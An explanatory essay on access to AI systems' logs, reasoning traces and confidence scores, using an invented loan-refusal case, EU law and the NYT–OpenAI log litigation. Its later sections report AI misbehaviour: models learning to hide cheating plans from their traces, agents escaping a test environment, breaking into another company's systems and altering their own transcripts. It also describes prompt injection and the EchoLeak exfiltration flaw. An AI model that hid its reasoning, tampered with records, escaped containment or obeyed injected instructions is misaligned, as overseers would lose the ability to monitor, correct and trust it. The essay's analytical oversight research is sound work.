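# Who should see an AI system's logs, reasoning traces and confidence scores

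## The signals an AI system leaves and the people who want them

An organisation that uses an AI system accumulates records about it. Software around the system keeps logs of what it did and when. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which leaves a reasoning trace, and some systems give a confidence score for how likely the answer is to be right. These are the main oversight signals, which are records that let someone check the system's behaviour.

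Companies keep most of these records for their own engineers. A person the system turned down, a regulator who suspects discrimination and an auditor who has to test a company's promises also have reasons to want them. But the records also hold personal data, trade secrets and sometimes hints for getting around the system, so a disclosure that helps one of these people can hurt another.

### One refused loan

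An invented case illustrates most of the distinctions. A lender screens personal loan applications with a system that runs on a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The lender buys access to the model from the AI company that built it. A loan officer opens an application, the system recommends refusal, the officer accepts the recommendation, and the applicant gets a letter. The application includes twelve months of bank statements, which show monthly payments from a former partner, M. Keller, who has never heard of the lender. This set-up is fairly ordinary. Banks already let AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

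The AI company is the developer, which builds the underlying model. The lender is the operator, which uses the system on its own cases. The loan officer is the user, who types to the system or reads its output. The applicant is the affected person. The system advises on the applicant's case, but the applicant never uses it. With a chatbot, the user and the affected person are often the same person, so it is easy to forget that they can be different people.

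*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a "provider" as a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" as one that uses a system under its authority. "Operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors. A lender that built its own screening system around the model it bought could well be both a provider and a deployer.

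Keller is a data subject, someone whose personal data the records contain, but is neither a user nor an affected person. (The applicant is also a data subject, as is the loan officer, whose staff number is in the log.) The European Data Protection Board (2020), in *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive*, calls someone in Keller's position a "silent party". The guidelines concern payment apps and place credit checks under general data protection law rather than the payments directive, but their example is similar: a person makes a series of payments into someone else's account, and a firm with which that person has no dealings processes the account number and the amounts. The board concluded that a payment firm cannot put the data to new uses by asking for the silent party's consent, because it would have to process the person's data to ask and has no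 legal ground for doing so. Bank statements can also reveal trade union membership through a fee, religion through a donation, or illness through a psychiatrist's bill.

### What the records look like

A log is a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, tool calls (requests the model sends to other software), versions and human interventions. For the refused application it might run:

```
2026-11-12 09:41:07  A-20871  start      screener 3.2, credit policy v12
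2026-11-12 09:41:09  A-20871  tool call  read_statements(last 12 months)
2026-11-12 09:41:52  A-20871  output     recommend: refuse
2026-11-12 09:43:30  A-20871  human      officer 117 accepted
```

The entries show which version of the credit policy applied, that the system opened a year of statements, and that the officer accepted the recommendation after 98 seconds. They don't show why the system made the recommendation or what the officer did in those 98 seconds. Logs can include much more. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) counts all of an agent's inputs and outputs as part of its activity log, which here would include the statements themselves.

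It also matters who wrote each entry. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside. For one email, the agent's own log shows a confirmation in its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval on file. In the loan case, the fourth line would be stronger evidence if the lender's staff login system had written it than if the screener had. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao observes that it does not specify which records settle a given claim.

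A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, also called its chain of thought. An excerpt from the same case:

> The applicant earns a salary of €2,900 a month and pays a landlord €1,300 in rent. M. Keller paid in €650 a month marked "rent" until July but has paid nothing since. Keller is probably a partner who moved out. The applicant now carries the full rent, which is about 45% of salary, and the policy limit is 40%. I could count freelance income, but there are only three payments. I refuse the application.

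The trace gives a reason that the applicant could dispute, perhaps because a new flatmate pays in cash. But the same few lines contain a guess about Keller's private life and the lender's internal limit, so the passage the applicant most needs is the one that Keller and the lender would least like to release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log this kind of detail, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, so that "authorised parties" can reconstruct a decision. The hard part is deciding who counts as authorised. A trace is also only text that the model produced, and readers need separate evidence to know whether it matches the computation behind the answer.

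The confidence score is the shortest of the signals, such as the 0.81 in *refuse, 0.81*. It is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. A system is well calibrated if these estimates match how often it is right, so about 81 of every hundred recommendations scored 0.81 should turn out correct. Calibration is hard to check for refusals. If "correct" means that the applicant would have defaulted, the lender never finds out, because it didn't make the loan.

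### Who wants what, and what they fear

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that one trace rarely serves every audience without translation. The developer's engineers want everything that bears on a fault, including the whole sequence of steps, the errors and the state of the surrounding software. They fear a competitor getting the same material, because outsiders can train an imitation on a model's outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also warn that log-probabilities (the model's scores for each possible next piece of text) can let an analyst work out the model's size and architecture.

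The lender wants to catch bad decisions early and to be able to show later that it followed the law. Its stated worries about disclosure are familiar from older credit scoring. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) says lenders usually defend closed algorithms by citing the fear that consumers will game them and competitors will get the intellectual property. The lender may also not want to hand over evidence against itself. The loan officer needs enough information to judge the recommendation before accepting it, but also worries about disclosure, because those 98 seconds are a record of the officer's work as much as the system's.

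The applicant wants a reason specific enough to contest, and wants their bank statements shared no more widely than necessary. Ordinary logs may not supply such a reason. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) cites a 2023 circular in which the US consumer finance regulator stated that lenders using AI may not rely on a standard checklist of reasons unless those reasons reflect the actual factors behind the decision. The paper found that most agent software produced logs good enough for debugging, but that in a live deployment in regulated finance, none produced on its own the record of each decision that a lender needs to give those reasons. This is partly because several programs may share a decision, with one fetching documents, another reasoning about them and a third combining the results.

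Keller mostly wants nobody to read further, and perhaps wants the guess about moving out corrected if it is wrong.

A regulator wants to know whether the lender broke the law. To detect discrimination, it has to look for patterns across many refusals. It has some reason to keep its methods secret, since a lender that knows which records the regulator will compare can make them look better. An outside auditor wants to test a claim, such as "a loan officer reviews every refusal". According to Zhao, nobody can audit that claim until the lender specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Some of the auditor's fears are legal. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, lists claims of copyright or contract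 violation among the risks to researchers.

Public documentation so far serves the builders best. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers, manuals and other documents on AI agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only one clearly showed a way for someone to challenge what the agent had done. One person did most of the coding, the sample was hand-picked, and companies may have complaint routes that these documents don't describe. Still, the coding is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

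### The choices in a grant of access

"Access to the records" is too vague to agree or disagree with. Whoever grants it has at least these things to decide:

| Choice | Options | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Which signal | Log, reasoning trace, confidence score | The applicant gets the trace but not the score |
| In what form | Raw, summarised, aggregate | The trace as written; a summary without Keller; refusal rates by age group |
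| How many cases | One, or all | This refusal; every refusal in November |
| When | Live, or afterwards | The officer sees the score before deciding; the regulator reads the log in spring |
| To do what | Read only, or run tests | An auditor resubmits the application without Keller's payments |
| With what right to publish | None, after company review, free | The auditor's findings stay with the lender; the auditor posts them |

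The choices interact, because the number of cases needed depends on whether the aim is to contradict the lender's claim or to support it. Under Zhao's rules, a single authenticated refusal that no officer reviewed is enough to contradict the claim, provided that the log which should hold the review is complete for the period. An applicant with one file can therefore sometimes prove the lender wrong. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every refusal and that each one conforms.

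A full trace may expose sensitive data, but a short summary may omit what someone needs to challenge a decision, so Shi and DiFranzo recommend different views for different readers, all tied to the same identifier and source record. Someone reading live can still stop the refusal, while a later reader can only explain or reverse it. Zhao also separates live and later records from those that exist before the system runs, such as the screener's settings, which show what it could do with an application but not what it did.

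How much access a tester needs depends on the question. NTIA judged that inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination, while its commenters thought that much deeper access might be necessary to assess the damage from malicious use of advanced models. Evaluators call access black-box if it covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box if it includes some of the internals, and white-box if it includes all of them. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, adds that an auditor may need access from more than one company. In the loan case, for example, the lender has the case files and the developer has the model. Testers also need time, and Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of advanced models get anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Publication is a current issue for embedded assessors, the outside evaluators who work inside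 AI companies. The company may hold a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove information from the report.

### Why not publish everything, or nothing?

Trask and colleagues give two general reasons why publication goes wrong. The first is the copy problem. Whoever receives a piece of information can usually copy it and use it for anything, and the publisher can't take it back. The second is the bundling problem. It is often impossible to release only the relevant fact, because people can't trust it without its context. Removing Keller from the trace would leave the 45% figure unexplained, but keeping Keller in would expose a stranger's private information just so that someone could check one refusal.

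Publication would not end the argument either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly predicted reoffending. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both sides used the same data but disagreed about which measure of fairness counted.

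A simpler problem with secrecy is that it leaves only the lender's account of the refusal. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the system that acted may also generate the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify the action. In the loan case, one model could produce the recommendation, the trace and the 0.81, so agreement among them would prove very little. Showing everything to one trusted overseer helps, but that overseer then knows more than anyone else and could misuse the information. Trask and colleagues call the resulting need to watch the overseer the recursive oversight problem.

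### Structured access

Structured access gives chosen outsiders defined, controlled use of a system or its records, a middle option between giving them a copy and giving them nothing. The idea in this form dates from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), which dealt with models at a time when researchers were debating whether to release them openly. Shevlane argued that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A company can therefore let people use a model without giving them the file. The early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers could use over the internet but could not download. This let OpenAI set rules for its use, watch for breaches and cut off offenders. OpenAI would have lost most of that control if it had released the file. Charnock and colleagues apply the term to outside evaluators, who can run some deeper tests on a model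 through a controlled interface without receiving its parameters.

The idea suits records less well than models, because a reader who has seen Keller's name in a log cannot unsee it. But the auditor can still query the records remotely, for example by asking the lender for the refusal rate among applicants under 25. The lender sends back a number and keeps the statements. Trask and colleagues had already described arrangements of this kind as structured transparency, in which rules set in advance govern who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. One of their illustrations is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a bag without revealing its contents. They expect cryptographic methods to let outside auditors test a credit-scoring algorithm for fairness while the algorithm itself stays private.

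Someone still has to decide who gets access. Shevlane considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers, who may make decisions for commercial reasons, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead. That is possible, but structured access does not itself bring it about. Trask and colleagues similarly concede that their own tools will enforce whatever flow of information the designer wants, and a lender designing such a tool would want a different flow from the one Keller would choose.

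## Logs: what is recorded, who holds it and who can get it

A lender can set rules for releasing only the records it holds. When its system runs on another company's model, some of the most useful records are on that company's servers.

### Where the records of one refusal end up

The lender's software typically sends requests over the internet to a model that the developer runs. In that arrangement, the refused application leaves records in these places:

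| Step | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant submits the form | Application file, time of receipt | Lender |
| The screener writes its request to the model | Prompt containing the credit policy and the applicant's details | Lender, with a copy at the developer |
| The model asks for bank statements | Tool call | Both |
| The lender's document server answers | Server entry and the statements it returned | Lender, with a copy at the developer once the text goes into the next request |
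| The model works towards a recommendation | Reasoning trace, exact model version, results of the developer's safety filters | Developer; the lender gets whatever the developer sends back |
| The recommendation arrives | Output and confidence score | Both |
| The officer accepts it | Staff login, time of the click | Lender |
| The lender writes to the applicant | Letter | Lender |

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company that uses GPT, Claude or Gemini controls the prompt, the context and the guardrails around each call, but not what the developer logs. Its influence comes through the contract, which can set how long the developer keeps the data.

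Suppose the applicant asks whether Keller's missing payments counted against them. The lender may reply that it received only a recommendation and a short summary, and that the reasoning took place on the developer's servers. The developer may reply that it doesn't know who the applicant is. It files requests under the lender's account, can't tell which one concerned application A-20871, and has promised not to show the lender's data to outsiders. Both replies can be true, and the applicant still doesn't have an answer. If the lender bought the screener from a software firm, that firm may also give a reply that doesn't answer the question.

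*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the question of how a duty to give access to user logs would apply when one company builds a product on another's model, since each company has only part of the information. The paper also notes that the developer could reasonably refuse access because the logs can reveal how the operator uses the model. In this case, they would reveal the lender's credit policy.

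A contract could fix much of this. The lender can store the developer's request number beside its own application number, so either company can find the matching record. The contract can specify which company must answer and how long the developer must keep its copies. The two companies have to agree on this before the refusal, because the records may be gone afterwards.

### What an investigator needs

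Suppose the refusal was a mistake. A new flatmate has been transferring €600 a month to the applicant since August, and the system took no account of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, sorts the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how the developer or operator built the system. Perhaps the screener's code cut the statements off at July before passing them on. Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings, such as a document server that returned an incomplete file. Another is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in material it will read. Bank statements are open to this, since anyone who sends the applicant one cent can write in the payment reference. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the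 system handled what it received: the model may have seen the transfers and taken them for a friend repaying a debt. (The paper uses the term without assuming that the system thinks as people do.)

The lender's log reads "recommend: refuse" in all these cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the text that the screener passed to the model, the file that the server returned, and the reasoning trace. The paper sets out which causes each kind of record can help to identify. Logs from the surrounding code can help to identify system factors, while user prompts and outside information can help with contextual ones. Reasoning traces, the model's outputs and actions, and details such as timestamps can help with all three kinds of cause.

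The investigator may also want to run the case again. This requires the same model version, settings and inputs, so the paper recommends that companies record changes to each version. Some facts never reach the activity log. For example, if an agent works in a web browser, its log may not show that the user agreed to a site's data policy in an earlier session.

The paper recommends that developers and operators store complete inputs and outputs by default, both for the model and for the components around it, along with anonymised user and session identifiers. An incident report would contain a redacted version, and investigators could ask for the rest. The company would delete the records after a default period unless someone had opened an investigation, but could keep them longer in riskier settings, such as helping people with financial decisions. The paper cites Anthropic as a model for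 this. In 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the lender had signed one of these, the only records would be those it kept itself.

It is still uncertain how well the framework works in practice. Its worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Using public information, the paper could name likely causes in every category. But it could not determine whether Copilot had failed to recognise that the instructions came from an outside source or had recognised this and complied anyway, which would need different fixes. This is good evidence that public reports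 contain too little detail, but it doesn't show that full logs would have settled the question, particularly as the paper accepts that a reasoning trace may not match the reasoning behind an action.

### The European duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires some logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to keep logs automatically throughout their life, and the records must help to identify risks and let companies monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. A lender therefore has a good deal of freedom over what its log contains.

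Providers must keep these logs under Article 19, and deployers must do so under Article 26(6). Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation those rules already require. Regulators can demand logs under separate powers.

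Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so they do little to bring together records split between lender and developer. The duty on providers applies to the provider of the high-risk system, here the screener. A company that only supplies a general-purpose model may not be that provider, in which case its own record of the request could fall outside both articles.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An applicant the lender refuses today can't rely on these duties.

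### The ChatGPT logs in court

The largest test of who can get an AI company's logs has been a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's answers because they claim, among other things, that the answers reproduce their articles.

Some of those answers were disappearing, because OpenAI deletes chats when users ask it to. In January 2025 the magistrate judge declined to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them. By May she still had no clear answer, and she ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

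OpenAI argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang replied with the hypothetical case of a user who finds a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many people did this, the remaining chats would no longer be a representative sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that at a hearing in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason. It was still only an inference, and Wang had asked the parties for a way to find out whether the deleted chats differed from the others.

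OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved in October. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts.

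By then the parties were arguing about how many chats the publishers could read. The publishers had proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample came from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers (those who, like the lender, connect their own software to the model). The publishers expected to receive the whole sample, but OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

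In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that its de-identification process removes names, contact details and numbers but is not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone. A conversation about someone's immigration status or finances is still private without the name. The users were not part of the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also pointed out that the same court had refused to make the Times hand over its own chat logs. The Techdirt article *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticised the order for a different reason, arguing that with a little work people can link much of almost any "anonymised" dataset back to individuals.

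Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out his reasons. He accepted that the smaller sample, the de-identification and a protective order limiting use of the material safeguarded privacy adequately. He reasoned that chats unrelated to the publishers could still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people generally use ChatGPT for. He also said no authority required the court to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed the company's right to keep them.

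That last point is persuasive when applied to the person who typed, but much weaker for the people they typed about. Someone in Keller's position gave OpenAI nothing, and removing the name would still leave "€650 a month marked rent until July" in the text.

The court had the better argument in favoring the full sample over a search. If OpenAI ran the search, it would control the index and the matching rules, and the publishers would have had difficulty checking what it had missed. Any scheme in which an auditor sends a question and the company sends back a number has the same weakness. OpenAI had told the court that it compresses stored chats, so only details such as the date can be searched until it decompresses them. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegation that the company deleted logs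 and concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers base this partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony. It remains one side's accusation, but outsiders could hardly have tested OpenAI's account without a court's backing.

OpenAI complied with the production order. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant, so the release was a form of structured access under a judge's supervision. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing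 protected text.

OpenAI has since used the logs in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which OpenAI's expert counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The figure comes from one side of the case, but the publishers have the same sample and can check it. Both sides have asked the court to decide central issues without a trial. It had not yet ruled as of 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

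### When the user has died

Families usually start without a court order, and their access to logs may depend on whether they can unlock a phone. After Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in April 2025, his parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and used them in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

The estate of Suzanne Adams was in a harder position because it wanted another person's chats. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after long exchanges with ChatGPT, some of which he had posted online. The estate sued OpenAI that December and complained that the company had declined to provide the full conversations. It sought them to learn what part they had played in her death. A rule that passed an account to the user's heirs would not clearly help a claimant like this, since Adams was not the user.

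In 2018, Germany's highest civil court ruled that a 15-year-old girl's contract with Facebook passed to her heirs, much as letters and diaries do. She had died under a train in Berlin, and her parents wanted to read her messages to learn whether she had killed herself. The court held that the privacy of the friends who had written to her did not outweigh the parents' claim. Chatbot conversations contain no messages from friends, which makes the heirs' case somewhat easier. But people may tell a chatbot things they deliberately kept from their family.

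### Keep everything, or delete early?

The argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows in advance which record will matter. The flatmate's transfers look trivial until someone disputes the refusal. Selective deletion is worse than deleting all records after the same short period, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to delete. Wang had this worry about ChatGPT users, and an operator could likewise delete its embarrassing cases.

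Logs that a company keeps for one purpose can be used for another. OpenAI retained tens of billions of chats in the ordinary course of business, and some of them became evidence in a dispute about newspaper articles. If it had routinely deleted chats after 30 days, it would have had far fewer to produce. Early deletion gives only partial protection, because once a lawsuit is under way, a court can order the company to stop deleting, and continuing to delete may look like destroying evidence.

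Logs can be stolen as well as obtained by court order. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet with more than a million log entries, including chat histories. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends complete logging, which would put a second copy of the applicant's bank statements in the lender's log, and perhaps a third at the developer. An employer can also use the records against its own staff. An auditor can see from the log that an officer spent 98 seconds on a refusal, but a manager can use the same data to rank officers by speed, and officers who know this may well spend less time on each case.

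The lender would probably do best to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The four lines in its basic log contain versions, times and the officer's decision, but nothing about Keller. It could keep those for years at little risk to outsiders, provided it bars managers from using them to rate staff. They would show whether an officer accepted each recommendation. The statements, prompts and traces are much riskier to store. The lender could delete them when the time for challenging a decision runs out, or after the legal minimum if that is later, and suspend deletion of a file as soon as someone complains. The developer would have to follow the same timetable, or the lender's deletion would achieve little. But if a pattern of unfair refusals emerges only after several years, the basic log may help to show that it happened, while the material needed to find out why will have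 been deleted.

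## Reasoning traces: who may read them and how readership changes them

The reasoning trace comes closer than any other record to explaining the refusal, but the lender may never have had a readable copy. If the lender's screener runs on a recent Claude or GPT model, the developer may return the recommendation with only a long string of encrypted characters in place of the reasoning.

### Raw, summarised and encrypted traces

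A raw trace is the text exactly as the model wrote it, including ideas it abandoned. A summary is a shorter version that another program writes for people to read. An encrypted trace is the whole raw text, scrambled with a key that only the developer has.

Developers send customers text that customers can't read because a model's work on one task often spans several requests. The lender's model stops when it needs the bank statements and continues once the screener has fetched them. To continue properly, it needs its earlier reasoning, so the developer either stores that reasoning or gives the customer an encrypted copy to send back. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's account of the practice, explains that customers are meant only to return the copy, not to read it. The lender can therefore have the complete reasoning behind the refusal in its own database but be unable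 to read it.

By late 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave ordinary business customers the raw traces of the models it hosts. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no display setting returns them. OpenAI offers only summaries. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever runs it gets the raw traces. A customer found this to be true of gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight model, in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* on OpenAI's forum.

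| Reader | Anthropic's hosted models | OpenAI's hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Summary, on request for newer models; encrypted trace | Summary on request, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the organisation; encrypted trace if OpenAI isn't storing the conversation | Raw trace |
| User of the customer's product | Whatever the customer passes on | Whatever the customer passes on (in OpenAI's own ChatGPT, a summary) | Whatever the operator passes on |
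| Outside assessor | Depends on a separate agreement | Depends on a separate agreement; after a security breach in July 2026, two organisations read about 1,300 transcripts | Raw trace, by running the model |

Anthropic now shows customers less of its models' reasoning than it used to. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. Newer models return the summary only on request, and the customer pays for the full trace either way. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes looking for the reasoning in the files of a coding session and finding a 600-character signature with no text. Anthropic's documentation at the time offered the full version only under an enterprise agreement. A customer who asks a recent Claude model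 to repeat its reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

Some Claude models also write progress updates between steps. In the loan case, a model might write that the statements have arrived and that it will compare rent with salary next. Anthropic describes these updates as notes for the person watching, separate from the reasoning. They would help the loan officer follow the work, but they are poor evidence of how the model reached its recommendation.

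### Why developers withhold the raw text

OpenAI set the pattern of hiding reasoning traces from users in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the announcement, which cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. OpenAI wanted a trace that it had not trained to follow its content rules, because such a trace might reveal a bad plan. But the trace could then also contain material that the rules keep out of answers, and OpenAI did not want users to see that. Willison, who builds software on these models, was unhappy with the decision. According to Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, customers who connected their own software to o1 paid for all of its reasoning but at first didn't get even a summary of it.

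OpenAI now explicitly gives a competitive reason for restricting reasoning traces, which is to prevent distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A raw trace is especially useful for distillation because it contains the worked solution as well as the answer. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation if the customer switches to another organisation's account or to a less capable model, and calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation". Since version 6.2, it has also done this when someone edits an earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic says only that summaries prevent misuse.

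Customers and developers disagree about whether this is worth the trouble. The software engineer Goedecke accepts that OpenAI may keep its traces secret, but calls it "a bit underhanded" to advertise the resulting interface as an improvement when it is a workaround. The secrecy is also imperfect, as the blog post *What Is Reasoning* refers to an August 2026 paper that showed how to extract traces from closed models.

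Protecting traces is still useful when some leak, because a competitor needs a great many and anything that makes each one harder to get will slow it down. But the fear of distillation is a poor reason to withhold a single trace. Nobody could train a rival model on the one behind the refused loan, and a contract could bar an auditor from passing on a few hundred. The lender's credit policy and Keller's privacy are better reasons for caution in the loan case.

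### How an audience changes the trace

There is a stronger argument for keeping raw traces from the public, which is that publication could make them less informative to everyone:

1. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. As long as a developer never scores the trace, training does not directly discourage a model from writing a bad plan in it.
2. Overseers can therefore look for bad plans in the trace, sometimes before the model carries them out.
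3. Once the public can read traces, some of them will embarrass the developer. The guess about Keller's private life could end up in a newspaper.
4. The developer then has a reason to penalise traces that look bad.
5. A model can avoid the penalty by behaving better, or by behaving the same way and leaving the plan out of the text. The training rewards both.
6. If the model learns to leave the plan out, overseers see a clean trace while the behaviour continues.

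Asimov's Addendum names this worry as one of OpenAI's two main incentives for hiding o1's traces. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported experimental support for the worry. When they penalised a model for traces that showed an intention to cheat, much of the cheating continued but the traces revealed it less often. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, warned that the ability to monitor traces may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

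The weakest part of the argument against publishing reasoning traces is the assumption that a developer embarrassed by them will train the model to make them look better. The developer could instead tolerate the embarrassment. Anthropic returned full traces with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and people can read the raw traces of open-weight models. Publication may tempt developers to train the traces, but how much damage follows depends on whether they do.

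The usual reply is that a developer can leave the raw trace untrained and still show the public a summary. Anthropic's arrangement fits this fairly well. A different model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. If a summary embarrasses the company, Anthropic can retrain the summariser without affecting the reasoning.

I think this reply succeeds as an answer to the public-readership argument, though it has a price.

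Someone who reads only the summary can't tell what it left out. The summariser might drop the guess about Keller, which would be welcome, but it might also drop the remark that the model could have counted freelance income, which the applicant would want to see. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. An outsider would have to compare a sample of summaries with the raw traces to check that, and so far only assessors with special access can do so, usually with limits on what they may quote.

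A summary also does nothing about readers inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the evaluator METR investigated with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and found that the agents had looked into altering their own transcripts, apparently because they assumed an automated scorer would read them. No such scorer existed. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Expecting a reader seems to have been enough to prompt the alterations, even though no member of the public was involved.

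### How well a trace reflects the reasons for an answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that led to the answer. Monitorability is a lower standard, which AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* explains as the ability to predict from a model's stated reasoning what it will do. A trace can omit much and still be monitorable if it includes what an overseer is looking for.

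In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether reasoning traces are faithful. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

In the loan case, the equivalent of the hint might be the applicant's postcode. Even if the postcode influenced the recommendation, the trace might cover only rent and salary, and the applicant would spend weeks disputing a reason that wasn't decisive. An auditor could test whether the postcode mattered by resubmitting the application with a different one, which works whether or not the trace is faithful.

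The hint test may understate how informative traces are for harder tasks, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk, argues that current models need the written trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. If so, a model planning a long computer intrusion is likely to leave some evidence in its trace. Comparing rent with salary is easy, so the trace behind a loan refusal is probably weaker evidence than the trace behind an intrusion.

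OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a broader set of tests, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some of them, like the hint test, change something in the task and check whether the trace reveals the effect of that change.

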